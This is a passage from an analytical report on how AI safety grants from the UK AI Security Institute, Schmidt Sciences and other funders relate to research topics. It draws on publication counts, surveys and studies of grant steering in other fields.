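The last two are also at Stanford and appear in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio is also one of the expert advisers who guide the project's "direction and research focus", according to the AI Security Institute. One adviser's organisation was therefore working on the kind of research the advisers helped to define. This overlap is not evidence that he influenced the award, because the institute had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess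 full proposals.

The project that comes closest to political research is by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They plan to design institutions and "rules of the game" for AI systems in use, and to give policymakers tools for governing how those systems behave. One of their subjects is memory design. A company cannot make an employee forget a confidential file, but it can erase the file from an AI system's memory, which may allow rules that would not work for people. The project focuses on governing AI systems, and its description does not address who should govern the companies that own them.

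Even if Bergemann and Morris's project were counted as political and Duchi's as sociotechnical, because deciding whose preferences to collect is partly a social question, six of the eight would still be technical. These are not a random sample, but AISI chose the projects by LawZero, Silverstein and Bergemann to illustrate the range of its awards. If the 60 had included many studies of power or inequality, AISI would probably have picked one.

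The difference in money is larger than the difference in the number of projects. A systemic grant was worth at most £200,000, so the ten sociotechnical projects in the main count received no more than £2 million in total. The Alignment Project awarded £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The ELLIS grant alone pays for five full-time researchers for two years.

### Winners of Schmidt Sciences grants

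Schmidt Sciences described all 27 of its first projects as efforts to develop "technical methods for testing and evaluating" large language models. By that description, all are technical and most or all are evaluation research. Some might count as other technical research if the team mainly develops a way to make models safer, but none would be political or distributive. The awards match the call for proposals, which had excluded policy and governance.

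The best-known winners are all computer scientists. They include Bengio; Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*. Daniel Kang and Bo Li of the University of Illinois also won grants (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*).

Schmidt Sciences funds research on jobs through a separate programme, AI at Work. It says the winners study subjects such as American drivers who compete with autonomous taxis. The AI safety awards alone do not reflect the organisation's interest in who loses from automation.

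### Winners' earlier work

The social researchers among the systemic winners mostly continued with subjects they already studied. Neff had co-chaired the advisory group for the TUC's proposed AI and Employment Bill, and said at the time that AI safety "isn't just a technical problem" (quoted by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy). The Cambridge team was building on research that another university scheme, ai@cam, already funded. Babuta's group belongs to a centre whose mission is to strengthen UK security through research on emerging technologies. AISI selected these researchers but did not redirect them to a new topic.

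It may still have influenced their methods. Neff went from advising on a draft law to designing ways for workers to monitor AI, and AISI had asked for practical methods of that kind. But a union researcher could have good reasons to make the same move without a grant. For instance, a monitoring guide is useful even if Parliament never passes the law.

*Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, from the Oxford Robotics Institute, describes two Oxford projects that won grants. Bibi, a machine learning researcher, said the grant would advance an "important line of research", which suggests that his project continues existing work. Hawes, a roboticist, called his project with Ruth Chang, a philosopher in the law faculty, "the first steps" toward AI that helps people with hard choices. Chang is known for the idea of parity, which applies when neither of two options is better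 but they are not equally good either. A person choosing between two careers may face such a choice, and an AI system that only ranked the options would hide the difficulty. This grant supported a new combination of subjects and drew a philosopher toward building AI.

The clearest signs of redirection are in the Alignment Project. Bergemann and Morris are applying tools from economics to AI alignment, and Kahn is applying tools from particle physics. AISI had invited this kind of work. None of the three seems to have given up research on inequality or political power to do it.

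### Rejected and missing proposals

An award list contains only proposals that researchers submitted and a funder accepted. The list of systemic grants therefore omits more than 280 rejected applications, and without them it could support opposite conclusions about what AISI prefers to fund.

AISI has not published how many applications were technical, so it is unclear whether choosing ten technical and ten non-technical projects favoured either group. If 210 of 300 applications were technical, 4.8% of the technical proposals and 11.1% of the others succeeded, so the selection favoured social research. If only 90 were technical, the success rates were reversed and the selection favoured technical research.

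The absence of political winners is similarly hard to interpret. On average, one in fifteen proposals succeeded. If AISI had received 15 political proposals and treated them like the rest, there would be about a 36% chance that none won. With 45 proposals, the chance falls below 5%. The absence is therefore good evidence of biased selection only if AISI received several dozen political proposals.

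Many proposals on subjects outside the funders' calls were probably never written. A scholar who studies the ownership of AI companies, for example, would have seen little point in applying to the Alignment Project or to Schmidt Sciences. Any such steering happened when academics read the call, so it would not appear in a list of awards or rejected proposals. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project show that many researchers wanted money for alignment, but not how many would have preferred to study something else.

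The lists of funded projects do not show which ones would have gone ahead anyway. The Cambridge team already had a related grant and might have done a smaller version of the work without AISI funding. LawZero might have built its system with other donors' money. If so, AISI's grant freed that money for something else, and the grant's effect can't be judged from the project's title.

AISI could answer some of these questions from its records of the 62 shortlisted proposals that failed to win systemic grants and the 41 that failed in the Alignment Project. Researchers could sort these proposals by the same rule as the winners. The groups are small and exclude applicants rejected in the first review, but the comparison would separate AISI's final choices from applicants' preferences much better than the winners' names can.

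## Publication counts and researchers' own accounts

Researchers published about eleven times as many AI safety papers in 2025 as in 2021, but the number grew fastest before AISI or Schmidt Sciences had announced any grant winners. Papers on AI ethics also multiplied at the main computer science conferences, so there is little sign that safety research displaced them at those venues. In interviews, researchers describe studies they could not afford to do, but none of those quoted says they changed topic to win a grant.

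### Money and papers since 2021

The genealogy data set, the source of the earlier figures on Open Philanthropy's spending, is the broadest attempt to compare the field's funding with its output. It lists 323 events, including 79 itemised grants worth $763.6 million. Its compiler also searched the preprint server arXiv for phrases specific to AI safety, counting each paper once. The search found 351 papers from 2021, 427 from 2022, 890 from 2023, 2,191 from 2024 and 3,813 from 2025.

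The new programmes probably did not cause most of this growth. The number of papers grew fastest in 2024, when it rose about two and a half times, and neither AISI nor Schmidt Sciences had announced its first academic winners by the end of that year. NSF and ARIA had begun paying researchers, but for a few dozen projects at most. The new grants may explain part of the increase in 2025, and they will probably have a larger effect on papers from 2026 onward.

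Spending by older donors does not explain the timing well either. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety fell from $81.7 million in 2021 to between $28 million and $50 million in 2024, depending on the estimate, while the number of papers rose sixfold. Itemised grants from all funders rose 38%, from about $242 million in 2022 and 2023 to $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. More than four times as many papers appeared in 2024 and 2025 as in the previous two years.

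Funding and paper counts also diverge by topic. The compiler calculated that interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its funding and the field's overall ratio of papers to dollars. Papers on training models from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 with no itemised grants, because companies adopted the method as a standard way to train chatbots. Governance, by contrast, had few papers relative to its funding, which rose from $0.4 million in grants in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. However, policy institutes publish many of their results as reports that a search of arXiv would miss.

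The ratio for interpretability depends on which funding is counted. The data set includes only $1.04 million in interpretability grants. It lists a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company, separately because investors expect a return. Including that investment would cut the ratio from 37 to about 0.75, meaning slightly fewer interpretability papers than expected from the field's funding. The grant figures also exclude what AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams.

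A mismatch between grant topics and paper topics also does not prove that money has no influence. The largest category of grants, at $326.1 million, is field-building, which covers fellowships, new organisations and similar support. A student whose training was funded by a donor may publish an interpretability paper three years later, even if that donor never made an interpretability grant. The data set is therefore evidence against a simple version of the critics' claim, in which funders pay for a topic and papers on it follow, but it provides little evidence about the influence of money that brings people into the field.

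### How much went to evaluation

The data set appears to support the critics most strongly on evaluation. It has no itemised funding for the topic before 2024 and about $96.7 million in total, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. But most of that is funding for government bodies rather than grants to outside researchers.

| Source | Sum listed under evaluation |
|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $36.5m |
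| Australian AI safety institute | $19.7m |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10.0m |
| EU AI Office | $9.8m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10.0m |
| AI Safety Fund | $9.2m |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5m |
| **Total** | **$96.7m** |

The four government bodies account for $76 million. Excluding them leaves $20.7 million of plain grants, or 21% of the original figure. That still overstates what went to universities, because universities were a minority of the winners in the AI Safety Fund's latest round.

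Removing the whole Canadian sum slightly overcorrects, because that sum is the institute's five-year budget of C$50 million, some of which funds outside research through CIFAR. The awards CIFAR announced in February and March 2026 came to a little over C$2 million, or about $1.5 million at the data set's exchange rate. That is 4% of the Canadian sum, and CIFAR's earlier projects would raise the share. But little of this money clearly belongs under evaluation. Of the two alignment projects described earlier, only Bei Jiang's work on rare failures does, and not Yonatan Kahn's study of how models learn. Even if every Canadian dollar had gone to outside evaluation research, the corrected total would be only $57.2 million.

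The data set also contains an error in the other direction, understating Open Philanthropy's funding for evaluation. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks. The data set lists only $1.5 million from it for evaluation, and the rest may be under a general heading. Using the larger figure brings the total for plain grants to about $44 million. Evaluation therefore attracted substantial outside money, though less than half of what the data set suggests, and more than half of it came from a single private donor, Open Philanthropy.

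The UK's entry, mostly listed under field-building, has the problem noted earlier, because most of AISI's $159 million never went through a call for proposals. The taskforce's budget accounts for £100 million (about $125 million) of that sum. The taskforce and the four bodies in the table together account for about $201 million, or 26% of all the itemised "grants".

### Safety and ethics at the conferences

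AI safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and mapped the co-authorships. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, so contact between the groups depends on a few people.

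The 83.1% figure overstates the separation. By Roytburg and Miller's own classification, 51% of these authors had a mixed record, with keywords from both fields somewhere in their papers. Roytburg and Miller name separate funding streams, conferences and departments among the things that sustain the divide, but they have no data on grants and do not test whether separate funding matters.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found an even wider gap in what the papers discuss. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined ideas from both. It placed 95.4% in a category called "disengagement". They describe this as a deliberate refusal to engage,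 but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. A mathematician writing about how neural networks learn may have no reason to mention it.

Because of this separation, a funder that writes a call for proposals in the language of AI safety will mostly reach people who already work on safety, or technical researchers whose methods transfer easily. Ethicists are less likely to apply, so the money is less likely to change what they study, but it could still leave them with a smaller share of students, posts and attention.

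The best test of whether AI safety has displaced AI ethics at conferences is *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which argues that safety has overshadowed ethics and neglects harm to Black people. The study used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share also grew, from 4.6% to 6.0%.

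Ethics research therefore did not shrink at these conferences while safety research grew. The two were also not competing for a fixed number of places, since the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. The critics have more support if the three specialist ethics conferences are left out. At the machine learning and language processing conferences, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025, well behind safety. Publication counts also cannot rule out that ethics would have grown faster if safety had not become so popular.

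By Silva's figures, safety also seems to have been a technical field before the new funders arrived. Only 10.6% of safety papers from 2020 to 2022 mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and 11.3% did from 2023 to 2025. If the new funding calls had shifted the field from social to technical questions, this share should have fallen. Over the whole period, about 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and only 1% included studies of people.

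The language model's labels are imperfect. A second model's labels matched them for 98% of papers on whether to keep the paper as safety or ethics, but for only 85% on whether that subject was central to the paper. Silva also defined safety narrowly, based on what AI companies and safety researchers treat as serious risks, so social bias in language models usually counts as ethics.

### Papers on politics and distribution

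Counting ethics papers is a poor way to estimate how many papers address political and distributive questions. Many ethics researchers develop methods for making an algorithm treat groups equally and never ask who should control it or who profits from it. Silva's topic totals are closer to what the critics' claim is about.

| Topic | Classified as | Papers, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Safety | 761 |
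| Red-teaming | Safety | 422 |
| Alignment training | Safety | 398 |
| Other evaluation and auditing | Safety | 115 |
| Policy and governance | Safety | 21 |
| Regulation, public-sector AI and rights law | Ethics | 183 |
| Labour and data work | Ethics | 58 |

The last three rows total 262 papers, fewer than four in every thousand. Including the 883 papers on "allocative fairness" (whether AI systems distribute things like loans or jobs fairly between groups) would raise the total to 1,145. Those papers are about distribution in a broad sense, but they deal more with the decisions of a particular system than with who owns AI or how it affects wages.

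Evaluation, including red-teaming, also makes up a minority of the safety papers, at 537 of 2,182, or about a quarter. The true share is probably higher, because Silva left out the conference tracks for data sets and benchmarks, where researchers publish many new tests. Still, interpretability was the largest topic, even though the funding calls of 2024 and early 2025 gave it much less prominence than evaluation.

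These are six-year totals, so they cannot show whether political and distributive research grew or shrank after 2023. They also come from computer science conferences, while political scientists, economists and lawyers publish mainly in journals and books, which Silva did not search. A labour economist who switched from studying automation to testing chatbots would appear here as a new safety author, but the totals would never have included their automation research.

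Papers are harder to classify in databases that cover more disciplines. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses OpenAlex, an index that includes journal articles and book chapters, to find work on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. In its first stage, any paper with a word such as "control", "risk", "evaluation", "bias" or "governance" in its title or abstract counts as "AI safety & reliability". That puts a legal article on liability for biased decisions in the same group as an engineering paper that evaluates a chatbot's spelling. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, also takes a broad view, concluding that safety research covers far more than preventing human extinction. Growth in safety research is less useful for judging the balance between technical and political work when safety is defined more broadly.

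Measuring displacement properly would require counting papers on the politics and distributive effects of AI by year across economics, law, political science and sociology, and following individual authors through the period. None of these studies does this. The counts support, at most, the claim that such research is rare at computer science conferences, and it may have been just as rare before 2023.

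### Who paid for the papers

Authors usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, so acknowledgements connect money to research more directly than yearly totals do. A separate count of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to mid-2026 includes 2,328 safety papers. About 600 of these have a confirmed link to an organisation or funder listed as active in AI safety, either because an author worked there or the authors thanked it.

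Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, only about 5% of the total. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no such link.

These figures are a minimum because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and only part of each acknowledgements section. They also exclude papers inspired by a funder's call but not funded by it. Like the award lists, they do not show what researchers would have written without the grant. Even so, they make it unlikely that specialist safety funders directly paid for most of the expansion. Ordinary university budgets, general research grants and companies probably supported much of it.

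The acknowledgements also show how money can affect a field without topic-specific grants. MATS, a training programme that places new researchers with mentors, was credited with leading 48 papers, more than any other organisation. Such a programme can influence what people study early in their careers, when they are choosing a subject and have less to give up by changing it.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies receive more citations than others, draw on a more closed circle of research and rely more on recent work. A funder can therefore influence a field through the attention its papers receive as well as their number. Industry ties also extend beyond technical research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined 17 position papers on AI's ethical or social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that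 10 had at least one author with past financial ties to a large technology company.

### What researchers report

The most relevant interviews are in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), for which Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues asked why AI safety and ethics researchers seldom collect evidence from people, for example through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI. The survey included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers, 25 governance researchers and 10 who work mainly on philosophical or ethical questions.

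Respondents rated how much various obstacles had affected their research with people, from 0 for no effect to 4 for a large one. Lack of time had the highest average rating, 2.6, followed by lack of funding, at 2.3. Effects on careers and publications averaged about 1. The rating for lack of funding was highest among governance researchers, at 2.6, and lowest among technical researchers, at 2.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

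The interviews give one clear case of lost research. A technical researcher had a full proposal for a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but could not run the study after losing a major grant. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. This difference in cost can steer researchers towards computational work even if funders have no preference between methods, because a researcher without a grant can still afford to test a language model.

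Other accounts point instead to pressures of time and supervision. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies of people and wanted to go back to building benchmarks, which can be finished in a few months. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about improving benchmark scores planned to "shoehorn in" other interests while making the thesis look like conventional AI research. The student's plan shows why a technical title is weak evidence that a researcher has changed direction.

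Although some researchers reported a shortage of money, two sociotechnical researchers said their laboratories gave them enough support. Another, who reviews grant applications, saw funders becoming more willing to pay for sociotechnical work. A governance researcher said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence".

Bo and colleagues argue that calls framed around technical topics discourage proposals for research with people "before they are written", and give AISI's Alignment Project as an example. This is close to the critics' claim and plausible given how AISI worded the call, but it is the researchers' own interpretation. They cite no interviewee who read the call and decided not to apply. The study is also more about research methods than topics. Its category of research with people includes an experiment on whether people trust a chatbot too much, which does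 not address power or distribution, but can exclude a history of AI regulation, which may involve no interviews.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked 515 researchers to rate priorities among technical topics, and 53 did so. Respondents scored each topic from 1 to 5 for its importance in preventing severe harm, and again for how much progress an extra $10 million could buy in two years. A topic's "promise" was the product of its two average scores, with a maximum of 25. Tests of whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second, scoring 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for progress, for a promise of 20.22. Six of the top ten topics concerned evaluating dangerous capabilities.

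The survey supports the view that funders selected interests researchers already had, rather than changing their minds. Its respondents favoured evaluation before AISI launched the Alignment Project and, in nearly every case, before it opened the Challenge Fund. Five of them also said a lack of money to hire top talent was the main obstacle to progress on dangerous capabilities.

The survey cannot show that experts preferred evaluation to political research, however, because O'Brien and colleagues left governance and sociotechnical topics off the list. Of respondents who gave their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy or governance. The scores also rest on very few answers, with only three people rating the importance of the weapons tests. Many of those invited had written the papers used to define the topics. Offering $10 million over two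 years favoured work that produces measurable results quickly, as most evaluation does.

Neither study asked respondents whether they had changed topic to win a grant, and nobody quoted in either study says they did. This is weak evidence that researchers rarely change topic for funding, because they may not like to admit it, and some may sincerely remember a new interest as their own idea. Both studies also recruited people who were still working on AI safety or ethics, so they would have missed anyone who left because funding ran out.

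A researcher's direct admission that a grant had changed their topic would be stronger evidence, since it would show that at least one person had been redirected. It would not show how common the effect was, or whether the researcher would have changed topic anyway as AI became more important. A funder could find out more by asking all applicants, before announcing the winners, what they would study without the grant, and later comparing their answers with what they published.

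## Studies of grant steering in other fields

Research on other fields suggests that grants rarely move established academics far from their usual topics. No funder has run a call for AI safety research as an experiment, so the closest evidence comes from economists who studied targeted calls in American medicine and Swedish science. Military and philanthropic funders have helped change whole fields, but mostly over decades, and by changing how researchers work and train as well as what they study.

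### The price of a new topic

The most detailed estimate of what it costs to redirect a scientist comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) by Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School. He used records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists can propose almost any medical project in the NIH's open competitions, while its targeted calls set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrower subject, such as childhood brain tumours.

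A scientist who applies to a targeted call on an unfamiliar subject has to learn new material, perhaps buy equipment, and put off work they would rather do. Those who apply must think the possible grant is worth the trouble. Myers compared many scientists' decisions about whether to apply and used them to estimate how much money makes up for a given change of topic.

He measured the distance between each scientist's earlier papers and each call with an algorithm that scores two texts as similar if they share many terms, especially rare ones. There were about 140,000 potential applicants and 20.2 million pairs of scientist and call. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. In simplified form, his model is:

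chance of applying = a + b × similarity + c × money + d × expected number of rivals

Myers included the last term because a generous call attracts more competitors, which deters some scientists and hides part of the effect of money. He could not observe how many rivals each scientist expected, so he estimated the number by predicting everyone's chance of applying from similarity and money alone, then adding up the chances of all the other scientists for each call. Including this total raised the estimated effect of money by 73% to 91% in the versions reported in the online appendix.

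The ratio of b to c measures how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic. In one version, Myers measured similarity and money in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each typically varies. One standard deviation more similarity raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, and one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. A call one standard deviation less similar to a scientist's past work would therefore need to offer about 4.3 standard deviations more money to be equally attractive.

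Myers concluded that moving a scientist's next project by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it). The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the figure as an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small distance. In one of Myers's examples, researchers who have tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys could next test a dengue vaccine or a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV on the same species, and those two projects are about one standard deviation apart.

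Larger changes of topic cost funders more. Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change topic by 30%, far more than the NIH pays through any of its common grants. The lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024) give the elasticity as about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding produces a change of about 1%. The similarity of a call to a scientist's past work matters much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

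Targeted calls therefore mostly select people who already work on similar subjects. But Myers found that winning a targeted grant also led scientists to publish more than losing applicants did, and on subjects closer to the call. The comparison used differences in how much money NIH institutes had to spare. Reviewers score proposals alongside others from the same branch of science, but the proposals compete for money within institutes that mostly cover particular diseases, so two equally good proposals can have different chances of funding.

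It is less clear how long this lasts. In 2019 Myers wrote that both effects fade after four to five years, but according to the 2024 slides, redirections persist. Either way, the change outlasts most AI safety grants. Myers also found that targeting may be worth its extra cost, because the scientists who pursue targeted grants tend to be more productive.

The dollar figures may not apply to AI. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a computer scientist who starts testing chatbots mainly needs computing time. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. If scientists had avoided those subjects for other reasons, the estimates of the cost of changing topic are too high. But a labour lawyer who takes up AI evaluation makes a much bigger change than a virologist who switches vaccines, and would need years to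 learn the subject. The finding most likely to hold in AI safety is that academics respond more to how close a call is to their work than to its budget.

### Applicants who did not win

A later study suggests that a call for grant applications can affect people who never receive a grant. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) examined 21 calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018, on subjects such as cybersecurity and energy materials. The calls drew 1,234 applications, and 152 won funding. Mancuso and Broström scored how closely the wording of each scientist's papers matched the call, from five years before the call to five years after. They compared the applicants with scientists in Sweden who had similar records but had not applied.

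| Comparison | Extra movement toward the call's topic, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All applicants against non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants against non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners against rejected applicants | -0.016 (not statistically significant) |

Applicants moved slightly toward the funded topic whether or not they won. Mancuso and Broström think that writing a proposal gives scientists new ideas and contacts, and that many rejected applicants find other funding to pursue those ideas. If the same happened in AI safety, the Alignment Project's calls would have redirected many more people than its grants did, since AISI funded 60 projects and turned down more than 700 applications. Comparing winners with applicants who narrowly lost would not detect this effect, because both groups applied.

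Scientists who are already turning to a subject are the most likely to apply for money to study it. Mancuso and Broström matched people on their past publications but could not see unpublished work or plans, so some of the movement they attribute to applying may be selection.

Mancuso and Broström's result for winners also conflicts with Myers's. Myers isolated the effect of money better, because the NIH's budget rules gave similar proposals different chances of funding. But the Swedish calls covered computing and engineering, which are closer to AI safety than medicine is. Mancuso and Broström suspect that the Swedish funder did little to hold winners to the topic of the call. AISI and ARIA pay winners as they meet milestones, so their winners have less freedom to drift from the topic.

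Surprisingly, junior winners in the Swedish data, especially men, tended to move away from the call's topic compared with rejected applicants, although the evidence is weaker. Perhaps they had nearly finished the funded work when they applied and were ready for something else. Mancuso and Broström followed only lead applicants, so they would have missed a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher who entered the field because a grant paid for the job.

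### Military funding and AI research

Funders can also change how people work on a topic they already study. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Senior academics recalled that the defence agency DARPA once supplied "patient money" without asking for specified results. Researchers presented small demonstrations, and colleagues judged them by whether a machine had done such a thing before.

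By the early 2000s, benchmark scores had largely replaced those demonstrations. One interviewee gave much of the credit to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted metrics every year. Others named DARPA programme managers who had pushed for metrics earlier. Researchers could still work on translation or speech, but they now had to show higher scores to keep their funding.

The interviewees disagreed about whether this helped. Some regretted the loss of support for ideas that did not score well at first, including neural networks, which were out of favour until about 2011 and now underlie nearly all leading AI systems. Others said that shared tests had brought people together and shown that some elegant methods did not work. Nearly all the interviewees now consider benchmarks insufficient, though many still consider them necessary.

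Funding was only one cause. Statistical methods were also arriving from machine learning, and the field was growing too large for its members to judge each other's work informally. The interviews also rely on memories of events more than twenty years old. Still, this case is the closest precedent for the critics' concern about evaluation, because a funder's demand for measurable progress seems to have helped change what researchers in an AI field counted as a good result. One interviewee knew linguists who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them. This may be a sign of displacement, though the interviewee blamed the methods rather than the funding.

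Influence also runs from researchers to funders. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, started with 46,175 funding calls from a US government database and kept 7,187 documents issued by the Department of Defense between 2007 and 2023. They searched these by keyword, grouped calls that recurred from year to year, and used a topic model, which sorts passages by the words that tend to appear together. They then chose calls to study in detail, mainly from three long-running basic research programmes and from 101 DARPA documents found by searching for "AI".

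They call the relationship between the department and academics "mutual enlistment". The department enlists academics by presenting military needs as research problems, so applicants learn to describe their work in those terms. For example, a fellowship for "blue sky" research also requires relevance to national security. Academics also enlist the department, because officials build their plans around the methods that excite researchers.

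The wording of the calls changed accordingly. In 2017 and 2018, some described deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as having a "crippling fragility", and several barred applicants from using it. After about 2020, officials increasingly treated the use of deep learning as inevitable, though they still listed serious flaws. One fellowship programme's neuroscience section once included helping people recover from brain injuries, but later versions were largely about using neuroscience to improve AI and connecting soldiers to AI systems.

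The US Department of Defense's social science programme, Minerva, is a useful comparison for AISI's systemic grants because it shows that a funder can support research on political subjects while favouring scholars who use quantitative methods. Minerva funded research on society and politics, but in many years its calls for proposals listed better quantitative methods first.

Widder and colleagues read grant calls but did not follow the careers of the people who answered them, so they cannot show how many academics changed direction. They also used judgement to choose which documents to read closely, and they describe the results as indicative. But their account fits what happened in AI safety, where funders took many of their questions from existing academic work. If technical researchers helped to shape the funders' aims, then a technical call partly reflects the field's earlier preferences,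 and critics who blame only the funder overlook the researchers' role.

### A foundation and a new field of law

The John M. Olin Foundation's support for law and economics is one of the best-known cases of a donor building a field close to policy. Scholars in this field use economic reasoning to study legal rules, for instance by asking whether a liability rule gives factories enough reason to prevent accidents. Olin, an American chemicals and ammunition manufacturer, wanted to defend free enterprise. His foundation supported the field from the 1970s until the foundation closed in 2005. According to Jane Mayer's *Dark Money* (2016), it spent more than $68 million on law and economics.

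The money paid for professorships, student fellowships, seminars, research and centres at leading law schools, including one that opened at Harvard in 1985. The foundation also supported Henry Manne, a law professor who ran short economics courses for other law professors and, from 1976, for federal judges. The courses let established lawyers learn a new method without giving up their own subject, and the fellowships reached students before they had chosen a subject.

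Steven Teles, a political scientist, argues in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) that the donors succeeded partly because they backed able academics without demanding quick, measurable results. Scholars at the University of Chicago had developed the field's main ideas before the Olin Foundation began funding it, and the foundation helped those ideas spread and gain prestige. In the terms used here, it selected existing scholars and then helped them redirect the next generation.

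*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) also provides statistical evidence that the training worked. It found that almost half of federal judges attended Manne's course between 1976 and 1999. After the course, these judges used more economic language in their opinions and ruled against regulators more often than before, relative to judges who had not attended. James Piereson, who ran the foundation, later said that law and economics appeared neutral but leaned toward free markets and limited government. Critics of the AI safety programmes similarly worry that a technical approach can favour some political conclusions without anyone having argued for them.

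The case also shows that a donor with enough time can build a field around questions of law and power. Olin's foundation funded a few universities for decades and paid for permanent institutions. Most AI safety grants pay for projects that last between a few months and three years.

### When a grant is likely to redirect someone

The best-supported finding is that grants are most likely to redirect researchers who can reuse most of what they know. The contract theorists whom the Alignment Project invited to apply are an example, while an ethnographer would have much more to learn.

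Grant size matters less, but AI safety grants vary enough in size for it to have an effect. The table compares three awards with the extra $1 million a year that Myers estimated was needed for a small change of topic in medicine.

| Award | Length | Money per year | Share of the medical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200,000 (about $250,000) | 12 months | $250,000 | A quarter |
| $1 million | Three years | $333,000 | A third |
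| $5 million | Three years | $1.67 million | 167% |

Even these shares are too high, because they are calculated as if the applicant were certain to win. With odds of about one in fifteen, as in AISI's systemic scheme, a £200,000 grant has an expected value of about £13,000. That might justify spending a few weeks on an application, but it wouldn't justify retraining for years.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics in a national survey how hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms would affect their research. Longer grants made respondents more willing to take risks, but only if they were tenured professors. Academics without permanent posts may fear that a failed project will keep them from getting their next job, however long the grant lasts. Both longer and larger grants reduced the pressure to work quickly. Because the grants were hypothetical,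 these answers are weaker evidence than what people do with real ones.

Tenured professors can change topic without risking their jobs, but they have put the most work into their old one. Students and new postdoctoral researchers may have to take whichever topic comes with a salary. A grant could therefore redirect the junior researchers it pays without changing its lead researcher's interests.

A grant probably has more influence on what researchers study when they have few other sources of money, though none of these studies tests this directly. Scientists who dislike a targeted NIH call can enter an open competition instead, but a scholar of AI governance with few other places to apply may accept a grant that fits their interests less well. Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense, which must make military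 priorities hard for many of its researchers to ignore. The effect may also be stronger in the social sciences than in computer science, where academics can more easily find work or funding in industry.

On this evidence, a 12-month grant of £200,000 will mostly go to people who already work on the subject. It could lead a sociologist of work to add an AI case study, or a team to produce a monitoring tool as well as a paper. It could also redirect a junior researcher whose salary depends on it, at least for the year. It is unlikely to turn an established scholar of inequality into an evaluator of language models, because the money would run out before the new skills were of much use.

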